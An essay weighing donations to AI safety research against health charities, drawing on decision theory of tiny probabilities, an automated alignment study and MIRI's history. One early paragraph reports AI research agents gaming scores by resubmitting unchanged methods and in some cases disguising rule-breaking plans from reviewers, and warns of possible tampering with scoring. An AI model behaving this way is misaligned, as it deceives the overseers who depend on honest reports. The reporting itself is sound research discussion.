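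The contest favored the agents. They tried about 150 methods for each fault and kept the best score, which luck will have inflated, while the people could not test or revise anything. Chen and colleagues say for these reasons that it is not a direct comparison. Anthropic's chart for deception, which shows 85% for the agents and 20% for the people, is even less fair because it compares the agents' best method with the average of six human proposals. Anthropic says the agents' method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 65% to 70%.

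The difference in cost may matter more to a donor. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the chips for training. The people earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one untested idea.

The experiment gives less support to Shulman's 1,200-fold speed-up. Testing 150 methods for 30 minutes each takes 75 hours, or 15 hours if five agents each train one model at a time. Even if the agents had thought infinitely fast, the 48-hour search would still have taken about 15 hours. More chips would help, but the agents' main advantage was that they could try methods with little effort and keep going.

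These researchers were also agents rather than tools in Karnofsky's sense. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer, for instance by disguising a plan that broke the rules. The cheating did not affect the methods Chen and colleagues reported, but they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an AI more determined to get a high score might tamper with the scoring.

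In a smaller experiment, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit covering all ten faults, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the most relevant part of the study for superintelligence safety, because a weaker AI was correcting a stronger one. The gap in ability was small, though, and Sonnet had been working to raise the score on that same audit. Anthropic's security incidents also show that serious problems can go undetected despite good results before release.

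### Work that nobody can score

Every fault in the August study already had tests, so the agents could see whether they were making progress. Nobody has a test for whether a superintelligence will turn on people once it is able to. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that without such a test, automated safety research could be misleading even if no AI is trying to sabotage it.

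Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge unreliably, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that the next AI is safe to release. When developers train an AI on human approval, they teach it to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. In most sciences later experiments would expose these mistakes, but here the later experiment might be the release of a dangerous AI.

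Combining many results can also mislead, because they may share the same error. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next AI is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false in a way that undermines them all, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share such assumptions.

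Bowkis and colleagues also identify a weakness in Shulman's plan to divide the work into small tasks. Some of the tasks will still need judgement, and somebody has to combine answers that are uncertain and related. They think dividing the work may still be worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

This is a more precise version of Wei Dai's worry. Capabilities research usually has a score to improve, so AIs can speed it up the same way as in the August study, but much of safety research has no such score. The study weakens the claim that AI can't help with safety at all, but it barely affects his main claim, which is about the philosophical part of safety research.

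Donors could also fund narrow AI projects that build safety tests. A good new test is worth more than it used to be, because agents can now work cheaply on any fault that somebody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues propose software that would take a few examples of a newly discovered fault and build a realistic test for it.

### Choosing tools for existential security

A March 2025 proposal would extend this approach beyond research on AI models. It calls for "AI tools for existential security", meaning applications that help humanity avoid existential catastrophes. Some would help people see what is coming, such as forecasting systems and reliable fact-checkers. Others would help rivals cooperate, for instance by finding agreements that both sides prefer or checking that nobody is breaking a treaty. The rest would each target a particular danger, as automated safety research does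 for AI and screening synthetic DNA orders does for engineered viruses.

The reason for hurrying is that small differences in timing could matter a lot if a defence has to arrive before the danger. Suppose a defence against engineered viruses is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the danger to a year after it. Bringing it forward by three months raises the chance that it comes first from 50% to 62.5%. If having it first would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the gain for people alive today is

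0.125 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 1 million expected lives.

These inputs are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate. But the calculation shows that a good project has to bring the defence forward relative to the danger. A project that brought both forward by three months would achieve nothing.

A donor choosing a project would first ask how the tool reduces existential risk, then whether someone else would build it soon anyway. The last column below gives rough judgements.

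| Tool | How it might reduce existential risk | Who else would pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of new technology | Earlier warning of dangers | Governments and businesses |
| Automated negotiation | Agreements to avoid an arms race | Companies planning mergers |
| Checks on AI treaties | Confidence that rivals are keeping their promises | Few buyers without a treaty |
| DNA screening | Fewer chances to make a pandemic virus | Few buyers unless the law requires it |
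| Automated safety research | Safety methods that keep up with AI | AI companies, in part |
| Monsoon forecasts | Less hunger, and perhaps fewer wars | Governments, as in India |

The donor would also look for what is holding the tool back. It may lack good training data, a way to measure its performance, computing power or an interface that officials can use. Funding a shared test of negotiation tools could help everyone who develops them. The best test would reward improvements in negotiation without doing much to advance general AI.

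Some of these tools could do harm. A small group that coordinates better than everyone else might use the advantage to seize power. Tools that help people make credible promises can also help them make credible threats.

The proposal suggests that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now, and perhaps more than half later. One commenter preferred a figure closer to 5%. He expected companies to build forecasting and negotiation tools for their own use, and thought safety specialists should concentrate on automating safety research, for example by saving their notes and drafts as training data. The proposal's writers replied that whichever company was ahead would also have an obvious interest in safety research, and that a tool could be worth speeding up even if companies would build it eventually.

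Both sides were arguing about marginal effects, which probably differ from tool to tool. There is a poor case for another business forecasting product but a good one for DNA screening, because it protects everyone and few customers have a reason to buy it.

Most projects that help people soon would not make the list. The proposal mentions that a tool for growing more food might prevent hunger, and so war, and so perhaps an existential catastrophe, but it suggests that the most valuable tools probably act more directly. The best project for Indian farmers is also very unlikely to be the best one for human survival. A donor who cares about both may do better by splitting the money between a good weather forecast and a good DNA screening system than by looking for one project that helps a little with each.

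## Whether a tiny chance of a vast benefit should count

A donor can work out how small a chance of preventing extinction is worth paying for, even without counting anyone who isn't alive yet. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a health charity saves one life for every $5,000 and that a safety research group wants $10 million. The health charity would save 2,000 people with that money. Preventing extinction would save the 8 billion people now alive, so the two gifts save the same number of lives in expectation if the grant cuts the risk of extinction by

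2,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000025,

or 2.5 in 10 million.

Different inputs change this figure by a factor of a few. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) cites GiveWell's 2019 estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, prevented a young child's death for every $3,710. With other health benefits included, the estimated cost of doing about as much good fell to $1,690. At that cost, the grant would have to cut the risk by about 7.4 in 10 million. But counting Bostrom's future lives would make the required reduction more than a million times smaller.

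A grant with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would therefore save four times as many lives in expectation as the health charity, although it would almost certainly achieve nothing. A critic who accepts the one-in-a-million estimate has to object to multiplying probabilities by benefits.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known objection is a story that Bostrom published in 2009, building on informal discussions by Yudkowsky and others. In the version in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), a stranger asks a passer-by for $10 and promises in return to use magic to give her a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. She doesn't believe him, but she can't be certain that he is lying. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected gain is 1,000 happy days, which is well worth $10. If she thinks the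 chance is lower, he can promise more days.

She can refuse and still maximize expected value. Her $10 has other uses, and if payoffs that large are possible at all, she has little reason to think that paying this man is the most likely way to get one. But a philosopher can always change the details of the story so that paying has the higher expected value, and most people would still refuse.

People have drawn four lessons from Pascal's mugging. Some accept that a large enough benefit can justify a gamble, however unlikely it is to succeed. Some ignore chances below a threshold. Others limit how much a benefit or a gamble can count, and still others distrust the estimate that produced the large number.

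### A dilemma about long odds

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that each of the first three of these has a drawback. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. Next he offers 100 years, with 99.9% of that probability. Every swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by a thousandth, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

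Beckstead and Thomas call a person who makes all the swaps "reckless", because that person will give up any sure benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A person who stops is "timid", meaning that at some point they think no increase in the benefit, however large, makes up for a slight fall in the chance of getting it. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave that option aside.

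They give an example to show what stopping involves, though it may seem like common sense. A mechanism has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid donor might not trade this for a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. The mechanism is then improved in steps. After the first step, it saves 10,000 people in 99 out of 100 of the cases where it works and 999 in the remaining case, which is obviously better. The second step changes these figures to 100,000 and 998. After 1,000 steps, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. The donor refuses this final version despite having approved every step that led to it.

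### Accepting the gamble

Wilkinson defends what he calls fanaticism, which is close to recklessness. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria with certainty or to fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, this research might allow blissful minds to exist forever. Wilkinson admits that his intuition is against funding the research, but argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

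He points out that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one-in-100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People who treat a 1% chance as zero should distrust their feeling that a one-in-a-million chance is zero too.

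The usual reason for maximising expected value is that it works in the long run, because someone who takes enough gambles will get close to the average result. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and take too few gambles for long shots to pay off. Wilkinson thinks this may be right for decisions about one's own life, but not for moral decisions. How well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so even very unlikely gambles will eventually succeed if enough people take them.

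Kosonen's story shows the limits of this long-run argument. Every fifty years, Satan offers to flip a coin. If it lands on heads, he will create an enormous number of happy planets, and if it lands on tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terribly until his next visit. He makes 20 million offers, but the coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in all those flips is one in a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). Each offer has a positive expected value because the prize is so large, but a population that always accepts will almost certainly suffer for a billion years and get nothing. The argument therefore supports only gambles that people can take often enough to be likely to win some.

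Safety grants are far more likely to succeed than that, but extinction can happen only once, so donors can't count on results averaging out over many cases. They can only add together each grant's small chance of preventing it and hope that the total is large.

Accepting any odds would also create a problem for the case for working on superintelligence safety alone. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory must rank any chance of an infinite benefit above every guaranteed finite one. A donor who reasons this way should abandon medical scanners for superintelligence safety, and then abandon that for positronium, unless safety research has a better chance of producing an infinite benefit. If benefits have no limit, the argument favours whichever project is most likely to produce an infinite one, and it's hard to see how anyone could compare those chances.

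### Ignoring chances below a threshold

Monton prefers to treat small enough chances as zero. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested something similar in 1714. The difficulty is where to put the cutoff. According to *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, an account of Kosonen's later work, the naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day, a risk most people ignore. Condorcet used similar reasoning and arrived at one in 144,768. Monton considers the choice of cutoff "subjective within reason".

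Wherever the cutoff is, small differences matter far too much near it. Under Buffon's rule, a one-in-9,999 chance of saving one life is better than a one-in-10,001 chance of saving everyone on Earth. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that a cutoff also makes differences below it irrelevant. A factory owner who ignores a one-in-a-million risk of a leak has no reason to spend money on reducing it to one in a billion, or on ensuring that the leak would kill ten people instead of ten thousand.

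Barrington also objects that the rule gives different answers when people describe the same situation differently. "Ten years of happy life" might have a probability of one half, but there are countless ways to spend those years, and each has a probability well below the cutoff. Someone who describes the future in enough detail would have to ignore all of it. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) makes the related argument that a defender of the rule needs some procedure for deciding which unlikely outcomes to keep, and one kind of procedure brings back the fanatical conclusions the rule was supposed to prevent.

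Kosonen thinks that people who discount small probabilities face another serious problem, because others can exploit them. Suppose a donor ignores any chance below one in 1,000. Project X has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, and project Y will certainly save five. The donor chooses X, which saves ten people in expectation. Now suppose that the chosen project will go ahead only if it wins a lottery, which has a 5% chance of happening. Before the lottery, X has only a one-in-2,000 chance of saving anyone, so the donor ignores that chance and pays a dollar to switch to Y. If the project wins the lottery, X would again have a 1% chance, so the donor pays another dollar to switch back. The donor has then paid two dollars to end up with the original project. The donor could avoid this loss by sticking to a plan made in advance, but that would mean choosing Y after the lottery even though X then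 looks better.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version of the rule, which they call tail discounting. A donor ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the extremes at both ends, each with a total probability below the cutoff. The donor then chooses based on the remaining outcomes, using the extremes only to break ties. This solves the problem with descriptions, and it deals with the mugger, because a thousand quadrillion happy days is an extreme outcome with a tiny probability. They still consider it an especially implausible form of timidity.

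Tail discounting doesn't justify ignoring extinction, however. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that discounting small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for prioritising the far future. Part of her reasoning is that extinction is not an extreme outcome, because both better and worse futures are likely enough to count. In the worse ones, people and animals suffer so much that the world is bad overall.

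Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future worse than extinction, a 10% chance of extinction and an 89% chance of something better. A cutoff of one in 10,000 removes only the most extreme outcomes at each end of this range. A grant that lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.999975% shifts probability between outcomes that both still count, so the donor can't ignore the reduction of 2.5 in 10 million.

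### One gift, one grant or the whole field

A donor could instead apply the threshold to the chance that their own money makes a difference. The result then depends on how much effort is counted together, as it did for the researchers who each raised humanity's chance of survival by one in a million. The table assumes that safety spending breaks even with the health charity at every scale, so a thousand times as much money buys a thousand times the reduction in risk.

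| What the donor considers | Cost | Reduction in the risk of extinction | Above 1 in 10,000 (Buffon)? | Above 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's gift | $1,000 | 2.5 in 100 billion | No | No |
| One grant | $10 million | 2.5 in 10 million | No | No |
| One year of work by a large field | $1 billion | 2.5 in 100,000 | No | Yes |
| Ten such years | $10 billion | 2.5 in 10,000 | Yes | Yes |

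The value for money is the same in every row, yet Buffon's cutoff supports funding the ten-year programme while ruling out every gift that could help pay for it.

Kosonen uses an asteroid to show why this is a mistake. Humanity has many defences against it, each of them cheap and very unlikely to work. With invented numbers, suppose each has a one-in-20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, and 100,000 people can launch one each. The chance that every defence fails is

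(1 − 1/20,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.007,

so launching them all would save the Earth with a probability of about 99.3%. But if each person ignores chances below one in 10,000, nobody launches anything and everyone dies.

Kosonen answers that people should consider whether the group has a reasonable chance of success. She suggests that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000, a figure she considers conservative. That is above Condorcet's cutoff and below Buffon's. Counting only people alive today, it amounts to $12,500 per life saved, which is worse than the Against Malaria Foundation. If future people are also counted, she calculates that AI safety does better than the foundation if humanity lasts another 265 years.

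One reader of *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* asked why a utilitarian should care about a group's chance of success, since a donor can choose only among their own options. This is a reasonable objection to applying a threshold to a group's probability, but it doesn't undermine the case for donating. Someone who uses expected value doesn't need to consider the group, because one defence against the asteroid already has a one-in-20,000 chance of saving 8 billion people, which is 400,000 lives in expectation.

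Voting poses the same problem for probability thresholds. The chance of casting the decisive vote falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, while the number of people who benefit from a better government rises with it. Suppose a better government is worth $100 to each citizen, and the chance of deciding the election is one in 10,000 in a town of 10,000 people and one in 100 million in a country of 100 million. A vote is then worth $100 to the public on average in both places. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would vote for mayor but not for president, although both votes do the same expected good.

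Wearing a seat belt is a similar case. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about one in 100 and suggests that wearing a seat belt on one drive is part of a general commitment to reducing that larger risk.

Asteroid tracking differs from voting because the probability was tiny for the whole world, not just for each astronomer. Before astronomers began looking for large asteroids, they knew they would probably find none on course to hit the Earth. Few people think this made the search foolish, because astronomers could estimate the risk from craters and orbits. No such evidence supports the mugger's one in a quadrillion. This suggests that the mugging is absurd because so little is known about the probability, and not only because the probability is so small.

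### Limiting how much a benefit or a gamble can count

Instead of cutting off small probabilities, a donor can put an upper limit on value. Saving more lives is then always better, but each extra life adds a little less. One simple formula of this kind is

value of saving n lives = n ÷ (n + 10 billion),

which approaches 1 as n grows. The mugger can no longer win by raising his offer. Under this formula, no benefit at all with a chance below one in 10 billion can be worth as much as certainly saving a single life.

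The table shows how much the $10 million grant must reduce the risk of extinction to match the 2,000 lives the health charity would save.

| | Only the 8 billion people alive today count | Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives count |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on value | 2.5 in 10 million | 2 in 10 trillion |
| Value limited by the formula | 4.5 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million |

The limit on value makes the huge figures for future lives almost irrelevant, but it barely affects the case based on people alive today. A critic who sets such a limit therefore still has to show that the grant can't reduce the risk by a few parts in 10 million. A much lower limit would change this, but it would also imply that the death of everyone on Earth is not much worse than the death of everyone in a small country.

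Beckstead and Thomas point out that limits can make the right choice depend on events in distant galaxies. If the formula covers all good lives everywhere, and a trillion people have already lived good lives in another galaxy, the required reduction falls from 4.5 in 10 million to 2.5 in 10 million. Nobody can affect those lives or even know about them, so it is hard to believe that they should affect a donor's choice. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness even less plausible than a limit on goodness, because further years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

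Risk aversion, which means giving up some expected value for a safer result, is more familiar. Baez's preference for teaching students was an example. One way to model it is Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which replaces probabilities with adjusted weights. A cautious donor might weight a benefit by the square of its probability. The grant then breaks even with 2,000 certain lives if

p² × 8,000,000,000 = 2,000, so p = 0.0005.

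The required chance rises 2,000-fold, from one in 4 million to one in 2,000. But this donor is still reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because a large enough benefit makes up for any weight above zero, however small.

The calculation also assumes that the donor dislikes the risk of making no difference. A donor might instead dislike the risk that the world ends, and then caution favours the grant. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 10% and that the people the health charity saves would die in the catastrophe like everyone else. Squaring the 90% chance of survival gives the 2,000 lives a weight of 0.81. A small increase in the chance of survival raises that weight by 1.8 times as much, since the slope of p² at 0.9 is 1.8. The grant then breaks even at

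(0.81 × 2,000) ÷ (1.8 × 8,000,000,000) ≈ 1.1 in 10 million,

which is less than half the original figure. Safety research is a gamble for the donor but insurance for humanity. People who care about others, more than about having helped them, should be cautious on humanity's behalf.

Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always maximising expected value once they think about a whole series of decisions. Someone who chooses a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people over certainly saving five will probably save nobody, but if they make that choice 1,000 times, they have less than a 3% chance of saving fewer people than if they had always taken the certain option. This is convincing for ordinary grants. With one-in-a-million gambles, however, 1,000 attempts would still have a 99.9% chance of saving nobody, so the argument supports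 safety research only as part of a very large effort.

### Shrinking uncertain estimates

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* separates two kinds of low probability that people might ignore: a known small chance, as in a fair lottery, and a low degree of belief that reflects uncertainty about what the world is like. Karnofsky responds to the mugging by adjusting estimates of the second kind, without using a cutoff. A donor starts with a prior, which is a view of how much good similar gifts usually do, and treats a new estimate as a noisy measurement. The noisier the measurement, the closer the donor stays to the prior.

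If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the adjusted value is

(prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance).

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The formula averages the prior mean and the estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

As an invented example, assume that $10 million gifts save 2,000 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 2,000. A donor then compares three estimates:

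| | Estimated lives saved | Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health programme with good trials | 5,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 4,400 |
| Safety grant | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0.06% | 2,049 |
| Safety grant with a bolder claim | 800,000 | 800,000 | 0.0006% | 2,005 |

The health programme has the higher adjusted value even though its estimate is only a sixteenth of the safety grant's. Multiplying the claim by ten lowers the adjusted value, because the error grows with it. For the same reason, the mugger's promise is worth less the more happy days he offers.

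Everything depends on the prior, though. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 2,000 makes a gift that saves 80,000 lives practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. If the best gifts are often ten or a hundred times better than typical ones, it's more reasonable to apply the bell curve to orders of magnitude. Suppose that the prior is centred on 2,000 lives with a standard deviation of one factor of ten, and that the estimate of 80,000 has an error of the same size. The adjusted figure is halfway between them on that scale:

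√(2,000 × 80,000) ≈ 12,600 lives.

This is the median, and the mean is higher. The health programme stays close to 5,000, so the safety grant now comes out well ahead. A donor could use the same method to defend either choice. The disagreement is now about how much the results of past projects varied, which is a question that evidence can help answer.

On LessWrong, a critic objected that Karnofsky's prior amounted to near-certainty that some events could not happen. Karnofsky replied that the prior was about how good one action is compared with others, so it didn't rule out any particular event. Someone who thinks action A has a one-in-10-billion chance of saving 10³⁰ lives, while action B has a 50% chance of saving one, might have overestimated A's chance. They might also have overlooked that a person saved by B may go on to help many others, with some small chance of an enormous effect.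 Karnofsky expected further thought to turn up more reasons to narrow the gap between A and B than to widen it. The possibility of such indirect effects is also a reason not to treat a narrow AI project's measured benefit as its whole effect.

He added that evidence can quickly raise even a very low probability. If someone picks a whole number at random between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, each number has almost no chance of being chosen, yet listeners should believe the result as soon as that person announces it. A donor can likewise give a project a poor score today and revise it sharply when good evidence arrives.

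### A small part of a plausible plan

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky denied that he had ever asked anyone to accept a bargain like Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. He said a donor's chance of success might be tiny for either of two reasons. The route to a safe superintelligence might be almost hopeless, with its supporters using the size of the payoff to end the argument. Or the route might have a serious chance, but the job is so large that each extra dollar raises that chance only slightly. He said that only the first case resembles Pascal's wager.

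Two invented cases show why it matters which of these a donor faces. In both, $10 billion pays for the whole plan and each dollar contributes equally:

- The plan raises humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points. A $10 million grant then adds one in 10,000, or 400 times the break-even figure.
- The plan raises that chance by one in a million. The same grant adds one in a billion, which is 250 times too little.

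A donor who gives $1,000 would have a tiny chance of making the difference whether the plan is good or bad, so the donor can't judge the plan by the size of that chance and has to examine the plan itself.

Yudkowsky didn't rely on expected value for his own choices. He said he would not take up a long-term project with a chance of success as low as one in 2,000, though he sometimes avoided dangers that were equally unlikely. He thought the world should have at least one project with a better chance of saving it, which would make the hopeless ones a waste of money. He also thought it was bad reasoning to claim that the decision stays the same however small the probability is, because someone who believes that no longer needs to look at the facts.

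His distinction is sound, but a good route isn't enough if it would succeed just as often without the donor's money. A commenter argued similarly that MIRI's supporters should consider the chance that humanity survives with MIRI and dies without it. That chance could be very low even if work on Friendly AI as a whole was promising.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were closer here than their long dispute suggests, since both thought a charity had to make a strong case for its impact. Karnofsky wrote that the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one. He thought donors should support a charity that works on existential risk only if it makes a strong overall case for its likely impact. He said his method ruled out only those that relied on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff and had no strong argument that they could make an impact. Yudkowsky also rejected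 arguments from low probabilities of large effects. Karnofsky didn't explicitly endorse the distinction between a small contribution and a hopeless route, and he probably still disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether MIRI's case was strong enough.

### How small a chance is worth funding

In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, some of MIRI's defenders discussed a 10% to 50% chance of making the difference. Shulman thought this range was much too high, and much higher than a donor needs to justify giving. The world economy produces about $80 trillion a year, so a 10% chance of averting an existential catastrophe would be worth trillions of dollars. A charity that costs a few million can be worth funding with a far smaller chance.

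He compared this with work that people already support. Most laboratories looking for a malaria vaccine won't find one, and most political activists never swing an election. Governments have spent tens of billions of dollars on nuclear and biological risks. They have also spent over $100 million on asteroids, although an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs has only about a one-in-100-million chance of hitting the Earth in any year.

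Shulman's asteroid figures imply a price. If the $100 million removed the whole risk for a century, it bought a reduction of about one in a million. At that price, a 10% reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth $10 trillion, and a $10 million safety grant would need to achieve only

$10 million ÷ $100 trillion = 1 in 10 million.

This is lower than the break-even figure of 2.5 in 10 million because the asteroid programme paid about $12,500 for each expected life, compared with the health charity's $5,000. So the spending shows that governments will pay for very unlikely benefits, but not that they got the best value. A donor who counts only people alive today and wants to save as many as possible should use the stricter break-even figure, which is still 400,000 times smaller than the 10% that people in the discussion were arguing about.

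## How likely safety work is to succeed

A $10 million safety grant does as much good as the health charity if it cuts the risk of extinction by 2.5 in 10 million. People disagree about whether any grant can do that, partly because they mean different things by success.

### What counts as success

The strictest test is whether a project solves the problem, by finding a way to make a superintelligence safe. A looser test supposes that humanity survives and asks how likely it is that everyone would have died without the project. A donor needs to know the reduction in risk, which is humanity's chance of survival with the project minus its chance without it. If the project never does harm, then

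reduction in risk = chance that humanity survives × chance that the project made the difference, given survival.

Suppose that a project has a 0.1% chance of solving the problem. It adds another 0.4 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival in other ways, such as persuading a company to delay a dangerous launch. The table puts this project in two invented worlds:

| | Bleak world | Hopeful world |
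|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives without the project | 1.5% | 89.5% |
| Chance that humanity survives with it | 2% | 90% |
| Chance that the project solves the problem | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that it made the difference, given survival | 25% | 0.6% |
| Reduction in risk | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The project saves an expected 40 million of the 8 billion people alive today in both the bleak world and the hopeful one. In the bleak world, it will almost certainly fail to solve the problem, but if humanity survives, there is a one in four chance that the project was the reason. In the hopeful world, humanity's survival would probably not be due to the project.

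### The dispute over a "medium probability"

By 2013 Yudkowsky had often argued that MIRI had a medium probability of success. A LessWrong user started the thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* to ask what this estimate was based on and what counted as success.

Yudkowsky answered that the estimate came mostly from taking the world at face value, and that nobody else appeared to be doing similar work. To him, success most obviously meant building a Friendly AI, and he thought an organisation that didn't intend to build one would be very unlikely to confront the hardest problems. But he wouldn't consider his life wasted if other people reused MIRI's work, or if future historians concluded that MIRI had mattered.

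A commenter called Furcas replied that this did not raise a very low chance to a medium one. Since Yudkowsky also refused to multiply a low chance by a huge benefit, Furcas saw no reason to donate. Yudkowsky asked why funding workshops and researchers wouldn't lead to progress, as it would on an ordinary mathematical problem. He suspected that people assumed a task must be hard because it is important. He added that extra effort makes little difference when many people are already working on a problem, but that this problem did not have many people working on it.

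Furcas said he doubted that MIRI would succeed, though not that it would make progress. He argued that MIRI had only one chance and was racing against researchers with the easier task of building a powerful AI of any kind, and that getting 80% of the way would not help if everyone died before MIRI finished.

Furcas was right that Yudkowsky's argument is incomplete. A person pulling alone on a rope tied to a mountain supplies all of the pull, but the mountain does not move. The lack of other researchers made it more likely that MIRI would deserve the credit for any success, but it was not evidence that anyone would succeed.

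As Furcas allowed, partial progress can still raise the chance of success. Suppose that the problem takes 50 years to solve, however many people work on it, and that a superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time between 30 and 60 years from now. Work that starts now has a one-in-three chance of being finished in time. If a small group has already done the first five years of it, the chance rises to one in two, although the group has solved only a tenth of the problem. If a superintelligence is certain to arrive within 20 years, those five years of work don't improve the chance, because the rest would still take 45 years.

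Furcas thought MIRI would almost certainly fail, but when asked how likely it was that MIRI would turn out to have been valuable, given a good future, he answered more than 10% and perhaps 50%. His two estimates are consistent, but they make a weak case for keeping the money. If MIRI has a 50% chance of having made the difference in a good future, then even a one-in-a-million chance of survival implies a reduction in risk of 5 in 10 million, which is twice what a $10 million project needs.

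Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, thought 10% to 50% was far too high. Much of his reasoning was that humanity had other ways to survive, which made it less likely that survival would depend on MIRI. A large part of the AI community could work on the problem once advanced AI was visibly close, and better forecasting or global governance might make the problem easier. He said that people such as Bill Gates and the AI researcher Peter Norvig already took the risk into account but thought it was too early to act.

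Another commenter asked Shulman why, in that case, he worked at MIRI. Shulman replied that he thought MIRI had reduced the risk of an existential catastrophe, though by less than ten percentage points, and that this was worth funding. Their disagreement was partly about wording, since the commenter would call MIRI valuable if it led someone like Gates or Norvig to take up the problem a couple of years sooner, while Shulman was counting only the cases in which MIRI prevented an existential catastrophe.

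When Furcas kept asking why the odds weren't low, Yudkowsky finally said that the impossible can sometimes be done, and that he didn't know how to estimate the probability of that. He gave the example of his AI-Box Experiment, in which he played an AI trying to talk a person into releasing it. But someone who can't estimate a probability has no grounds for calling it medium. A surprising success in one conversation is also weak evidence about a research problem that may take decades.

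### MIRI changes its mind

MIRI later became much more pessimistic about its own research. Since 2013 it had worked on "agent foundations", the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, and in 2017 it began a new programme that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2024). Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

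The following year he published a post with the half-joking title "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". According to a reply on LessWrong, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he argued that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should try to maximise the log odds of its survival. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Doubling the odds always adds the same amount, however low they were:

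- Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million doubles the odds. It saves 8,000 people alive today in expectation.
- Raising the chance from 50% to 67% also doubles the odds. It saves 1.3 billion.

The scale may help researchers who think their chances are terrible, because it makes small improvements look worthwhile, but it is misleading for a donor comparing safety research with medical scanners. The reply accepts Yudkowsky's first two claims for the sake of argument but calls the talk of dying demotivating. It prefers to talk about "outs", a term from card games for cards that could still win.

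In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky said of his two decades of work, "I consider myself to have failed." By then MIRI was changing direction. Its 2024 update made policy and public communication higher priorities than research, because MIRI now thought it "very unlikely" that researchers would learn to align AI in time to prevent extinction. Its leaders were also surprised by how seriously politicians and the public had taken the danger during 2023. They thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity too, but more likely to than any other plan they knew of.

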